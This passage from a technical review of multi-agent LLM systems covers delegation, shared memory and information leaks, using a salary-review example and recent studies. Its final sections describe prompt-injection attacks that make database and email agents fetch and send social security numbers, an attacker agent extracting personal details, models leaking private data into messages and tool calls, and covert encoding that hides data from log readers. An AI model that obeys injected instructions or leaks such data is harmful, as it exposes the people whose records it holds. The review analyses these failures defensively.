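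Orchestrators sometimes add errors as well as leaving things out. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) asked four models for sets of simple facts, such as the release years of five books. A single agent searched the web itself. In the delegated version, an orchestrator without web access handed each item to a subagent running the same model. For facts from before the models' training ended, both arrangements averaged 77%. For newer facts, the single agent averaged 75% and the delegated version 66%, or 64% when the orchestrator could choose whether to delegate.

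The orchestrator had to write tasks on things it had no information about. Asked about a new book called *The Calamity Club*, one orchestrator treated the book as a film and told the subagent to find the film's release year. Reports failed too. One subagent couldn't open a World Bank page because the site barred automated readers, but its report left this out, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that were blocked in the same way. Another subagent found the right year for a book, 2016, but the orchestrator rejected it because it recalled the year as 2022.

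The models in this study date from 2025, and newer ones may guess less. But need-to-know memory itself causes part of the problem. An orchestrator that never sees the payroll database still has to write instructions for searching it, and it is most likely to guess wrongly about data it has never seen.

### Training a model to delegate

A model can perhaps learn the skill of writing briefs. In *SearchSwarm*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to act as both orchestrator and subagent in web research. They began with detailed instructions for both roles. The orchestrator had to write each brief as if to a new colleague, explaining why the subtask matters, what has been established, what remains uncertain and which leads have been ruled out. The subagent had to provide a link for every important conclusion in its report. Only the orchestrator could decide the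 direction of the research, and subagents couldn't delegate further.

Lan and colleagues then ran models under these instructions on public research questions and recorded everything the models did. They kept an orchestrator's record only if its final answer was correct, and a subagent's record only if its orchestrator had succeeded. They also removed records with invented citations or repeated identical tool calls. In some runs, they paired a strong orchestrator with weaker subagents so that it had to check their reports more carefully. They then trained the model to reproduce the reasoning, briefs and reports in these records, but not the text the tools returned.

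The trained model scored 68.1% on BrowseComp, compared with 43.4% for the original model. The instructions alone did not help the original model, which never started a subagent, but they helped a larger model, DeepSeek V3.2. On 200 BrowseComp questions, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 47.7% without subagents, 50.0% with a delegation tool and a bare description of it, and 57.7% with the full instructions. The full instructions also made it delegate more often, so better briefs may account for only part of the gain.

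Roughly a third of the improvement from training seems to come from better research in general rather than better delegation. When Lan and colleagues took the delegation tool away, the trained model still scored 52.0% on the 200 questions, and the original scored 43.5%. The trained orchestrator also tended to use the links in reports to check its subagents' sources instead of looking for new ones. On GAIA, 26.4% of its tool calls opened web pages and 11.1% ran searches.

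This training filters briefs only by whether they lead to correct answers, so a brief that discloses far too much can still pass. Explaining why a subtask matters is useful in web research, and it may also help a subagent notice that a task is harmful. But if the orchestrator tells the email agent why someone's pay rise is small, it discloses that person's rating.

### Short debriefs and full transcripts

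A subagent's report leaves out most of its work, including failed attempts that could save the next agent time. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) measured what happens when an orchestrator can keep that work. Each system wrote programs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and had to prove that the programs met their specifications. Every system had 50 model calls for each of the 423 specifications. The table gives results for GPT-5.4.

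| Design | Specifications solved |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 95.0% |
| Orchestrator with short debriefs | 67.8% |
| The same, with an option to resume a subagent | 66.4% |
| Redesign around full transcripts | 81.8% |
| The same, with new subagents also starting from earlier transcripts | 88.2% |

In the original design, the orchestrator ran several subagents for up to five turns each. A subagent that failed returned a paragraph about what it had tried and what had blocked it. The next subagents spent much of their time looking up theorems that earlier ones had already found. In the first round, subagents made 11.5 searches for every proof they submitted, about twice the single agent's rate.

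Yao then let the orchestrator resume an earlier subagent with its context intact, but this didn't help. GPT-5.4 used the option on only 21% of the specifications, and resumed subagents searched even more. Yao suggests they were looking up theorem names from the orchestrator's new advice.

In the redesign, one subagent worked at a time, and the orchestrator read its full transcript before deciding whether to continue with that subagent or start another. The score rose to 81.8%, but Yao also raised each subagent's turns from five to ten, so transcripts may not explain the entire gain.

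The last change let new subagents start from an existing transcript instead of only the orchestrator's advice. This is a better test, although Yao also altered the orchestrator's prompt to favour earlier transcripts. In the second round, the subagents' average number of searches fell from 15.1 to 7.0. They were no more likely to find a proof in that round (18.0%, compared with 17.9% before), but they finished sooner, which left more calls for later attempts.

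The average amount of new text fell from 75,000 tokens per specification with debriefs to 55,000 in the final design, which keeps transcripts, because subagents repeated less work. However, Yao counts each token only once, however often a model rereads it, which favors designs that keep long transcripts. The single agent still solved more specifications than the final design, especially among the hardest, where it solved 87.1% and the final design 72.6%. Yao attributes this gap to the orchestrator's decisions, each of which can interrupt a long line of work.

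### The orchestrator as a bottleneck

In a star, a fact that one subagent has and another needs must survive one report and one brief. In a tree with three levels, a fact that passes between workers under different managers must survive two reports and two briefs. If each of those four steps preserves the fact 90% of the time, it reaches the second worker about 66% of the time.

Summarising summaries may be worse than that, because no later writer can recover what an earlier one didn't understand. Yibo Liu (2026) tested this in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, using 56 small games whose rules the agents had to work out. Either one agent played eight rounds and remembered everything, or eight agents played one round each and left the next a note of at most 300 characters. The designer's own notes showed that the rules fit within that limit, but the eighth agent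 did only about as well as the single agent had after four rounds.

Replacing the agent caused no loss if the new one received the complete record. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. When the writers could consult the full record of earlier rounds, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where it was largest. With GPT-6.1 Sol, these notes contained 47% of a game's rules, up from 24%. Liu's agents worked one after another rather than in a tree, but the result probably also applies to managers, since a manager that combines workers' reports is also summarising summaries. It would be safer to let the manager consult the workers' original records, if the access rules allow it.

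If agents discussed a task directly, the orchestrator would not have to relay information between them, but they could still fail to share it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment with "hidden profiles", in which the facts known to every agent favor the wrong choice. For example, four agents might all know the same strengths of one job candidate, while each knows a different strength of a better candidate. Groups of four discussed choices like this and then voted, in 400 episodes for each model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other Claude models 17% to 36% of the time. Single agents with all the facts scored near 100%.

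Most of these groups of agents did worse than a coin toss because the facts they all shared were misleading. Human groups have a similar weakness. A 2012 meta-analysis cited in *Consilience* (2026) found that people spend more time discussing facts they all know than facts only one of them knows. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) turned such experiments into 65 tasks for language models after its initial tests showed consistent failures.

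Anthropic's result is only partial evidence about hierarchies, because its agents were equals that could see a consensus forming and might defer to it. The payroll and performance agents never talk to each other, share few facts and don't vote. Their orchestrator could collect every fact and decide alone, much like the single agents that scored near 100%. But the orchestrator would have to ask for the right facts, and the subagents would have to find them.

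*TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested an arrangement closer to the salary assistant, in which a coordinator questioned the agents it chose and made the final decision. Across eight models and twelve collections of legal, financial, medical and software documents, the success rate fell by 22.9 percentage points when the necessary facts were spread across a team instead of being in one model's context. It fell by another 19.9 points when agents had to find their facts in longer documents. In one payroll-tax problem, an agent had to notice that an employer had paid someone called George $5,012.

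The coordinator's questions were part of the problem. In some financial tasks, one agent had all but one of the necessary facts. The coordinators nearly always questioned the right agents, but often asked about only some of what they knew. Performance fell more in teams with a coordinator than in teams where each agent responded to the whole problem in turn. When Park and colleagues replaced the coordinator's questions with a simple invitation to contribute, the extra drop was no longer statistically significant.

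Asking every agent to contribute can also lower success. In 44 tax problems, some agents whose documents contained no relevant facts sent messages anyway. When all agents reported at once, deleting those messages raised success from 21.2% to 68.9%. An orchestrator should therefore ask broad questions of the agents likely to have relevant facts, and subagents should be free to report that they found nothing.

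### What the remedies cost

The missing date can reach the orchestrator in several ways. The token counts below are rough estimates, except for the transcript's length, which comes from the earlier example of a subagent that made ten calls.

| Remedy | Added to the orchestrator's context | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A required field for the date of the last pay change | Under 100 tokens | Someone must foresee the need |
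| A link to each payroll record | About 300 tokens, plus 500 for each record opened | The records contain bank details |
| A follow-up question | About 200 tokens | The orchestrator must think to ask |
| The payroll agent's full transcript | About 24,000 tokens | It contains everyone's bank details |

A required field is the easiest way to prevent an omission that a designer can predict. Subagents in *RobotUse* (2026), a system for controlling robots, report under general headings, which cover the outcome and the reason for it, a current image, any revisions and any unresolved issues. General headings seem to help less when the agent writing the report hasn't understood the problem. In Yibo Liu's games, asking the agent to keep a record of what it had confirmed, ruled out and left open changed little. Telling subagents to report failed searches also brought only limited gains in Stojanovska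 and colleagues' experiments. The payroll agent had no reason to think the date was an issue, so a heading for "unresolved issues" wouldn't have helped, but a required field for the date would have.

Allowing longer reports can help. When Park and colleagues raised the limit on each message from 32 to 128 tokens, success with GPT-5.5 on legal documents rose from 55.3% to 78.6%. Raising the limit to 256 tokens brought no further gain.

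Links take up little context until the orchestrator opens them, and they let it check a report without trusting the subagent. *CoAct-1* (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2025) passes on original evidence directly. Its agents operate a computer, and when one finishes a subtask, a separate model summarises its work and the software sends the orchestrator the summary and a final screenshot. The orchestrator can see the result in the screenshot, but the software then clears the subagent's memory, so nobody can ask the subagent how it got there.

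Follow-up questions are efficient when the orchestrator knows what it needs. In another of Chu and Shen's tests, one agent has a manual of $K$ yes-or-no entries and another knows which entry matters. Covering the whole manual in a one-way message takes on the order of $K$ bits. If the second agent asks first, the question takes $\lceil \log_2 K \rceil$ bits and the reply takes one. For 64 entries, that is seven bits in total. With a limit of 64 tokens, asking first gave 100 correct answers out of 100, while sending as much of the manual as would fit gave 74.

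The advantage of asking disappeared when Chu and Shen encoded the manual compactly enough to send it whole. But with 1,024 entries encoded the same way, the model that received the manual answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly until they gave it more room to reason. Whether asking helps also depends on the model. Gemma, a small model from Google, failed to pass on the entry it needed in 32 of 50 exchanges and did slightly worse than with one-way messages.

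The salary orchestrator could use follow-up questions more reliably if it listed the facts that each pay rule depends on and compared that list with the payroll report. The comparison would show that the dates were missing. The orchestrator could then get them by resuming the payroll agent, which still has the records in its context, without reading the transcript itself. The bank details would stay with the one agent that already had access to them, but the software would have to store that agent's context until the review was finished.

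## Shared memory: who may write, who may read, and which version

A subagent's report goes to one reader, while an entry in shared memory can have any number of readers and remains after the agent that wrote it has finished.

In the salary review, the orchestrator wrote to shared memory a new salary of $54,080 for someone who wasn't due a rise. Suppose it then gets the missing date from the payroll agent and has to change the figure back to $52,000. How hard that is depends on where the wrong figure has spread since.

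### The life of an entry

Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, define a write to memory as

$$w = (a, c, s, t, p)$$

where $a$ is the agent that writes, $c$ is the content, $s$ is the scope (who may read it), $t$ is its place in time and $p$ is its provenance, a record of where the content came from. For the salary entry, $a$ is the orchestrator, $c$ is the figure, $s$ covers the department head and the email agent, and $p$ points to the payroll report. Software should fill in the author, because an agent could write any name. MemClaw, the memory service that Margalit and colleagues built, discards any identity an agent supplies and adds the one tied to its credentials.

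Other agents usually find the entry by searching. Many stores rank entries by how close their meaning is to the query, so last year's salary, the draft $54,080 and the approved figure rank nearly the same. Margalit and colleagues therefore treat similarity as only the first step. The store should then remove entries the agent may not read, deal with outdated ones and attach the provenance before it returns anything.

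When an agent reads the entry, the software copies it into that agent's context. Later changes to the stored entry do not change that copy.

A correction therefore requires the orchestrator to replace the entry, someone to refresh every context that contains the old figure, and agents to redo whatever they derived from it, such as the draft letter and the department's total. Provenance helps identify the work to redo. If the letter's entry records that it came from the salary entry, software can list everything that needs redoing.

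Deleting an entry can also leave its text behind. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* documents a store for agents that run on the company's servers. Every change saves a version, and these versions remain after the entry is deleted, usually for 30 days from when they were written. Removing the text from them takes a separate "redact" operation, which keeps the record of who changed what and when.

### Four ways to arrange a store

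The simplest design is a blackboard, a common pool that every agent can read. A store can also deliver entries to subscribers by topic, as on a message bus. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes frameworks in which such a message pool has long served as shared memory. A branch store belongs to one part of the delegation tree, and only agents in that part can read it. The most restrictive design gives each agent a private store, from which it must deliberately share entries.

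| Design | In the salary review | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blackboard | The email agent can read every rating | One secret or false entry reaches everyone |
| Topics | The email agent subscribes to "approved salaries" and gets all twelve | Secrecy depends on the writer choosing the right topic every time |
| Branch store | The payroll agent's own subagents share full records, which the performance agent can't open | A fact that two branches need has to pass through a manager |
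| Private, with explicit sharing | The orchestrator releases one approved salary to each email agent | An agent may not know that a useful entry exists |

The designs can also be combined. The survey describes systems that control access field by field, so a reader could see a salary but not the bank account beside it. It also describes systems that select part of the shared memory for each agent based on its role and a token limit.

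### A blackboard shared by a whole tree

In *ReAcTree*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of adding a blackboard to a hierarchy of agents. The agents do household tasks in a simulator, such as bringing a pudding and a juice to the coffee table. An agent with a complicated goal splits it into subgoals and starts an agent for each. It also chooses whether the subgoals must all succeed in order, are alternatives, or are independent.

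Each agent's context contains only the steps towards its own subgoal. If the agent looking for the pudding opens the fridge and sees the juice, the agent that later looks for the juice has no record of this. Choi and colleagues solved this problem with a "working memory", a table of movable objects and their locations. The software updates the table whenever any agent sees an object, and any agent in the tree can look up a location.

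On 100 test tasks, this raised the success rate of Qwen 2.5 72B from 48% to 61%, and that of LLaMA 3.1 70B from 32% to 58%. Six of the seven models improved, and the seventh stayed at 49%. The same memory raised a single agent's success rate much less, from 26% to 31% with Qwen 72B, as expected, since a single agent already has everything it has seen in its context.

Those agents also had a library of past examples to imitate. Without the library, working memory still raised the 72-billion-parameter model from 31% to 47%, but the 7-billion-parameter version went from 2% to 1%. Choi and colleagues think a lookup action confused the smaller model because its one fixed example never demonstrated it. The memory didn't help the smaller model, though a difference of one task can't establish that it did harm.

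This is nearly the easiest case for shared memory, with four advantages that the salary store lacks. The software records what the simulator shows, so no agent can enter a guess. The table contains nothing secret and lasts for a single task. Agents take turns, even on independent subgoals, so two of them never write at once.

### Permission to write

Designers often decide who may read an entry but not who may change it. According to *S-Bus* (2026), the agent frameworks LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI lack a way to give one agent ownership of a shared entry. Their users may never discover conflicts, or discover them only afterwards.

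Suppose the store contains the rule that no rise may exceed 4%. If the email agent reads it without permission, one more agent knows a budget figure, but if it changes the limit to 14%, the orchestrator may apply the new limit to all twelve people without any agent breaking the rules about reading. The email agent could make this change without malice, because it misread something or followed a prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in data. The performance agent is particularly exposed because it reads text that many people wrote.

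| Entry | May write | May read |
|---|---|---|
| Pay rules and budget | Personnel staff | Orchestrator |
| Current salaries, with dates of last change | Payroll agent | Orchestrator |
| Ratings | Performance agent | Orchestrator |
| Proposed salaries | Orchestrator | Department head |
| Approved salaries | Department head | Orchestrator; each email agent, for one person only |
| Letter template | Personnel staff | Email agents |
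| Draft letters | Each email agent, for one person only | Department head |

Each entry has one kind of writer, so a false rating can only have come through the performance agent. A hidden instruction in a review can still corrupt a rating, but it can't change the pay rules. Proposed and approved salaries are separate entries so that the orchestrator can't alter a figure after the department head has agreed to it.

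Ordinary software can enforce most of this table. A Tencent Cloud database guide includes a rule that stops read-only project members from adding records, whatever the agent attempts. In Anthropic's store, the file system rejects writes to anything a developer has attached as read-only. The default is read and write, so agents can alter every entry unless the developer changes that setting.

Anthropic allows up to eight stores per session, each with its own access setting. An email agent could therefore have two read-only stores, one with the letter template and one with a single person's approved salary, and a writable store for the draft. Access can't change once the session has started, so a developer who attaches the wrong store has to end the session, and by then the agent may have read that store.

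### Stale copies

Computer engineers faced a version of this problem decades ago. Each processor core keeps copies of recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory. When one core changes a value, the hardware updates the other cores' copies or marks them invalid. Yu and colleagues compare an agent's context to the cache and the shared store to the slower main memory behind it.

They divide the problem into two questions. The first is when, and in what order, one agent's writes become visible to the others. The second is what a reader should do with old or conflicting entries. Both are harder to answer for agents than for processors, because the entries are text that can conflict in meaning, and nobody declares which entries depend on which. In March 2026, Yu and colleagues wrote that no formal definition of consistency existed for such memory. In May, *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei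 and colleagues, 2026) still listed consistent shared state among the open problems. By June, *Always-On Agents* could cite a computer-checked study that defined several levels of consistency.

Most agent software has nothing like the hardware's invalidation. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, give the example of an agent that maintains an online shop. It reads a file that sets free shipping at $100, and then someone lowers the threshold to $50. Asked whether an order of $60 ships free, the agent answers no, because the old file is still in its context. In their definition, an observation $o_i$ is stale at step $j$ if it is still in the context and

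$$o_i \neq \text{read}_j(R)$$

where the right-hand side is what the agent would get by reading the same source $R$ again.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect on 40 questions that models can answer from a folder of documents. They planted a false fact in the documents and restored the true one as soon as the agent had read the false one. They compared doing nothing with three remedies. The first notified the agent that a file had changed. The second added a tool that showed the changes and blocked the agent from answering until it had used the tool. The third was their own system, Concord, which records the source of every passage in the context. If a source changes slightly, Concord edits the passage in place, and if it changes a lot, Concord removes the passage and tells the agent to reread the source.

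| Remedy | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tokens, all three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 24 of 40 | 1.56 million |
| Notice of a change | 26 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 1.66 million |
| Compulsory list of changes | 36 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 38 of 40 | 2.65 million |
| Concord | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 1.42 million |

Notices that a file had changed helped little, as agents that received them often still answered from the old text. This result is the most useful one for designers because notices are the easiest remedy to build.

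Concord's perfect score comes from favourable conditions. Every change went through a file-editing tool that Concord monitored, whereas changes in a company database might come from anywhere, so the software would have to check for them repeatedly or receive notifications. Liu and colleagues also introduced a change into every task, so the figures don't show how often staleness occurs in practice. Editing an early passage also prevents the provider from reusing its cached work on the text that follows, so Concord may save less money than the reduction in tokens suggests.

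Concord also replaces only what the agent read. If the orchestrator has already written "4% of $52,000 is $2,080" in its own reasoning, that sentence stays when the salary changes.

### Conflicting entries

Two agents can also change an entry at nearly the same time. Suppose the orchestrator reads $54,080 in the proposed salaries and prepares to correct it to $52,000. Before it does, the department head asks for $53,000, and an assistant enters that figure. If the orchestrator's write arrives last, it overwrites the $53,000 and nobody notices.

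Anthropic's store offers an optional check against this. The writer sends a hash, a short code computed from the text it read. If the stored text no longer produces the same code, the store rejects the write, and the writer has to read the entry again. The check prevents an agent from overwriting text it hasn't read, but it doesn't show which figure is right.

Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, try to decide that too, with fixed arithmetic instead of a language model. By default, each claim's score is

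$$\Psi = \frac{R + C + T}{3}$$

$R$ starts at 1 and halves every 24 hours. $C$ depends on the evidence, with 0.90 for a database record and 0.30 for an agent's unsupported claim, each reduced if the evidence is less relevant. $T$ is how often the agent has been right about that subject, and starts at 0.5. The agent's stated confidence does not affect the score. The system keeps the version with the higher score, but if the scores differ by less than 0.05, it keeps both, with the older one in force and the new one pending.

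The default settings would work badly for payroll data. Suppose a day-old entry from the payroll database gives a salary of $52,000, and an agent now writes $50,000 without evidence. The entries score 0.63 and 0.60 respectively, so the system keeps both. If the database entry is three days old, it scores 0.51 and the system chooses the unsupported figure. Salaries change about once a year, so $R$ should fall far more slowly. Jlassi and colleagues used half-lives of 7 and 30 days in two of their tests.

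On an artificial test of shared memory, wrong claims replaced right ones in 12.7% of the cases the method decided, compared with 23.3% under the usual rule that the last write wins. On questions with conflicting web sources, the figures were 3.9% and 12.2%. But the method left more cases undecided. It decided 57.7% of cases on the first test and only 20.6% on the second, while the usual rule decided about nine in ten or more on both. With twelve salaries, a person could look up the undecided ones, but a store with thousands of entries would need another way to settle them.

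### A test of a working service

Few people have measured these problems in a product that customers use. Margalit and colleagues did so with MemClaw in May 2026, running one experiment for each of the four failures they had named.

| Failure | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised leakage: an agent reads outside its scope | 24 agents in four groups search for eight secrets | Search returned the secret in 72 of 164 forbidden cases |
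| Stale propagation: updates don't reach other agents | Three agents look for each of 40 new facts from their own group | They found 117 of 120 |
| Contradiction persistence: conflicting entries remain side by side | 200 pairs of conflicting writes | The store accepted both writes in 90 pairs, and the newer replaced the older in all 90 |
| Provenance collapse: nobody can trace an entry | 50 chains of four entries, each derived from the one before | All 50 led back to the right authors |

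The leakage result is hard to interpret. In the experiment on new facts, search returned nothing to agents outside the group in 80 attempts, and Margalit and colleagues don't explain why the two rates differ so much. They also found a clearer fault, which let an agent with an entry's identifier fetch the entry directly, even if it belonged to another group, because that part of the software checked only the agent's company. The developers fixed the fault the next day, and the software blocked all 36 forbidden requests in a new test. The fault matters to any system whose reports contain links to records, because such a link is an identifier.

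MemClaw can also lose corrections, because it filters out near-duplicates before storing them and checks for contradictions only afterwards. A correction is often almost identical to the entry it corrects. "The new salary is $52,000" differs from "The new salary is $54,080" by a few digits, so the filter may reject the correction and keep the wrong figure. The store rejected 206 of 400 writes in this experiment, but some of those were repetitive test sentences rather than true corrections, and Margalit and colleagues couldn't separate the two. They recommend checking for contradictions first when an entry has a clear subject and value.

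When the detector did work, it favored the newer entry. That helps the orchestrator correct its own mistake, but it would just as readily let an agent with a false belief override a correct entry.

A search straight after a write found the new entry in a median of 0.83 seconds, about as long as any search takes. Writes were slower. In the contradiction experiment, half took more than 1.8 seconds, and the slowest 1% took 19 seconds or more when many agents were writing. An orchestrator can avoid stale reads from the store by waiting for each write to finish before it starts the next agent, but this adds the write time to the run.

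Margalit and colleagues tested their own product in one customer's account and didn't compare it with any other product. But they published the faults, which makes the good results easier to believe.

### Shared memory in products

Tencent Cloud's *TencentDB Agent Memory Tops 20,000 GitHub Stars in 90 Days* (2026) describes Team Memory, which the company released that August. Team Memory stores past conversations, a wiki made from project documents, a map of the code, and "skills" distilled from successful work. Someone who starts an agent selects a team, role and task, and the system supplies the matching material. For example, an agent that fixes bugs gets the code map and past troubleshooting, while one that analyses requirements gets the wiki. Every item has an owner, a version and a status, and administrators can set permissions by user, role and agent.

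*Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team* (Kerner, 2026) reports that new items in Team Memory are private until their owner explicitly shares them. Kerner found nothing in Tencent's documentation about how to correct or expire a fact that other agents have already used, or what happens when two agents' memories disagree. Version and owner records would help someone investigate a wrong entry, but they don't notify the agents that relied on it.

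Anthropic's new version of Claude projects, in beta on its Team and Enterprise plans since 30 November 2026, is closer to a blackboard. According to Anthropic's *What are projects?*, a project is one conversation, from which Claude divides the work into parallel threads that all start with the project's files, instructions and memory. If the salary assistant ran as one project, the thread that drafts letters would start with the same memory as the thread that reads performance reviews. A company that wanted to keep the two threads' memory separate would probably need separate projects. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* suggests stricter access for its memory stores, such as a read-only store for the whole organisation and writable ones for individual users.

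*Orchestration Is the Easy Part of an Agent Fleet* (Churchill, 2026) draws on a small firm's experience with a similar system to describe how a project's memory might go wrong. In its example, a project records that a release has moved to Friday. The date then moves to the following Tuesday, but only one thread receives the update. If ten threads read the old date, each makes the same mistake in a separate copy of the code. Churchill gives no measurements, but the recommended precautions take little effort: dating every entry, checking a remembered fact against the live system before acting on it, removing outdated entries on a schedule, and logging what each thread received. After a correction, that log also shows which agents may still have the old information in their contexts.

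## How information reaches agents that should not have it

A leak occurs when information reaches an agent or person not authorised to have it. In the salary review, the shared memory rules cover who may read and write each entry. But information also travels in briefs, reports and tool calls, and an agent can work out a figure it was never sent. Information can leak by four routes.

| Route | In the salary review |
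|---|---|
| An agent repeats a secret | The payroll agent's report includes bank account numbers along with the salaries |
| Someone tricks an authorised agent into fetching it | A hidden instruction in a staff record makes the payroll agent look up the directors' pay |
| A reader combines harmless pieces | An agent that knows a team's total pay and all but one of its salaries subtracts |
| A message carries a hidden meaning | An ordinary-looking report encodes a rating that people reading the log can't see |

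Each of these leaks can happen without any agent opening an entry that the access rules forbid.

### Repeating a secret

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that sent a patient's complete medical record to another agent and then returned a harmless appointment confirmation, so anyone who checked only the confirmation would have missed the leak.

To find out how common this is, they wrote 1,000 tasks in healthcare, finance, law and company administration. A typical task came with 29 private fields and required only 3 of them. Five models from 2024 did each task both as a single agent and as a coordinator with one worker. They counted a run as a leak if a message, memory entry or final output conveyed a field the task didn't require.

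Dividing the work between two agents reduced leaks in the final output to 27.2% of runs, compared with 43.2% for single agents. But messages between the two agents leaked in 68.8% of runs, and shared memory in 46.7%. In 41.7% of runs, something leaked inside the system but not in the final output.

AgentLeak applies a strict standard. If one hospital agent sends another a diagnosis the recipient doesn't need, that counts as a leak even if nobody outside the hospital learns of it. The standard suits need-to-know sharing because software often stores messages in logs that more people can read, but the figure of two runs in three doesn't measure how often outsiders obtained data. The share of runs with leaking messages also varied widely between models, from 28.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96.2% for Mistral Large.

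Half the tasks included an attack, such as a hidden instruction, but the attacks made little difference. Messages leaked in 69.3% of the runs without one, so the models mostly passed on too much information unprompted. In a smaller test of four agent frameworks, also without attacks, messages leaked in only 28% to 35% of runs. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the gap to the attacks in the main experiment, but its runs without attacks leaked about as often as those with them, so something else must explain the gap, perhaps the choice of tasks.

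Software that searches messages for the exact text of a secret would miss most of these leaks. In a breakdown of 226 leaks, 184 were paraphrases, such as a statement that an account balance exceeds $50,000 instead of the exact balance.

A tool call can send a secret outside the company, because another company may run the tool. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would put personal details into a tool call that they could see but had no permission to send. In each of 120 sessions, a model received an invented person's age, gender, income bracket and occupation and was asked to prepare a neutral product offer. The form for the tool call had fields for all four details. In five-sixths of the sessions, a memo also asked for them, with wording that ranged from a mild request to an order from a compliance manager.

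The instructions restricted the use of personal details in 90 of the sessions, and in 40 of those the model still copied at least one into the call. In the other 30 sessions, which had no visible restriction, the model did so in 20. Models that leaked anything leaked an average of 3.25 of the profile's four details.

The strictest instruction, which put the privacy rule above any memo, reduced leaks to 8 of 30 sessions. The three Claude models leaked in 8 of their 18 sessions, and the two DeepSeek models leaked in none. These small numbers come from one task, with one session for each combination of model, memo and rule, and the software captured the calls without sending them. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest overall leak rate, 5 of 24 sessions, but the software could extract a tool call from only 14 of its responses, so the other ten couldn't count as leaks.

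The text around the calls contained little warning of a leak. The DeepSeek models leaked information in 26 sessions, and a search of their responses found no signs that they were knowingly making an exception.

Permission to read something is different from permission to send it somewhere. The email agent needs a person's new salary to write the letter, but the access table for shared memory doesn't specify whether the agent may send that salary to an outside translation service. The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) points out that sharing accurate data can still violate privacy if the data goes to the wrong recipient or serves the wrong purpose.

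### How far a secret travels

Once an agent has repeated a secret, the topology affects who else receives it. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Topology Matters*, measured this with the Multi-Agent Memory Attack (MAMA) test. They gave one agent, the target, an invented document containing personal data, such as an adoption certificate with the child's name, date of birth and reference number. All the agents then discussed a general question, such as what the reference number on such a certificate is for. One agent, the attacker, was told to seek out information as if the task required it. In trial runs, models often refused when told openly to steal the data.

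Liu, Cao and colleagues tested groups of four, five and six agents in six topologies: the chain, tree, star and mesh, plus a circle and a star whose outer agents also formed a ring. In each of up to ten rounds, every agent read its neighbours' latest replies and wrote a new one. The leak rate is the share of 104 personal details that the attacker's last message contained or clearly implied. The table gives the average rates for six agents.

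| Topology | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh | 25.3% | 18.7% | 4.5% |
| Star with a ring | 23.6% | 15.0% | 2.6% |
| Star | 23.2% | 16.4% | 2.2% |
| Circle | 17.0% | 12.8% | 3.3% |
| Tree | 15.1% | 12.4% | 2.4% |
| Chain | 13.0% | 11.5% | 2.2% |

With Llama and DeepSeek, the mesh leaked most and the chain least. With GPT-4o mini, the tree leaked most, at 5.3%. GPT-4o leaked too little to rank the topologies reliably. The model mattered more than the topology, since GPT-4o in a mesh leaked about a third as much as Llama in a chain.

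The attacker's distance from the target explains much of the pattern. In Llama's six-agent circle, the attacker recovered 29.5% of the details when it sat next to the target, 15.4% from two steps away and 6.1% from three. With the target at one end of a chain, the rate fell from 21.8% for an attacker next to it to 1.3% for one at the far end. Each extra step requires another agent to repeat the detail, and agents often don't repeat details they have no use for.

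The star is the closest match to the salary assistant, but its 23.2% average gives equal weight to three placements that are not equally common. An outer attacker recovered 30.8% of the details from a target at the centre, an attacker at the centre recovered 26.0% from an outer target, and an outer attacker recovered 12.8% from another outer agent. In a star of six agents, 20 of the 30 possible pairings are between outer agents, so random placement would give about 18%. A secret in a star is most exposed at the centre, which is where the salary assistant's orchestrator holds everyone's salary and rating.

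Most leaks happened in the first two or three rounds, and rates hardly changed after the fourth, so ending long conversations early would prevent few leaks. Dates, times and places leaked most often. Names and official numbers such as social security numbers rarely leaked, but a date of birth and a town can still help identify someone.

In MAMA, each agent sends every reply to all its neighbours. In a real hierarchy, an orchestrator chooses what to put in each brief, so the hierarchy could leak less than MAMA's tree or star networks, or more if the orchestrator writes the briefs carelessly.

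### Tricking an agent that has access

An attacker who can't persuade an agent to share a secret may be able to make it fetch and send one. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built an orchestrator with two subagents, one that queried an employee database and one that sent emails. The database had a public table and a private table containing social security numbers. When an unprivileged user made a request, the database agent could not read the private table or learn that it existed, however the request was worded.

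The attacker was a user of this kind but could get text into the public table, for example by filing a complaint that the company's software stores there. The attack took effect when someone with the privilege asked an innocent question, such as which department a colleague works in. The database agent found the planted text while looking for the answer and treated it as an instruction. Because it was now working for a privileged user, it could fetch the numbers. Its report included a request to send them on, and the orchestrator gave that task to the email agent.

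The access control worked as designed, keeping the attacker out of the private table and letting the privileged user in. But it checks only whose request the agent is handling, and the database cannot distinguish queries the user wanted from queries that came from text the agent had read. It also doesn't control what happens to the data after a query. The email agent sent the data because its job was to send what the orchestrator gave it. Security engineers call a program misused in this way a "confused deputy".

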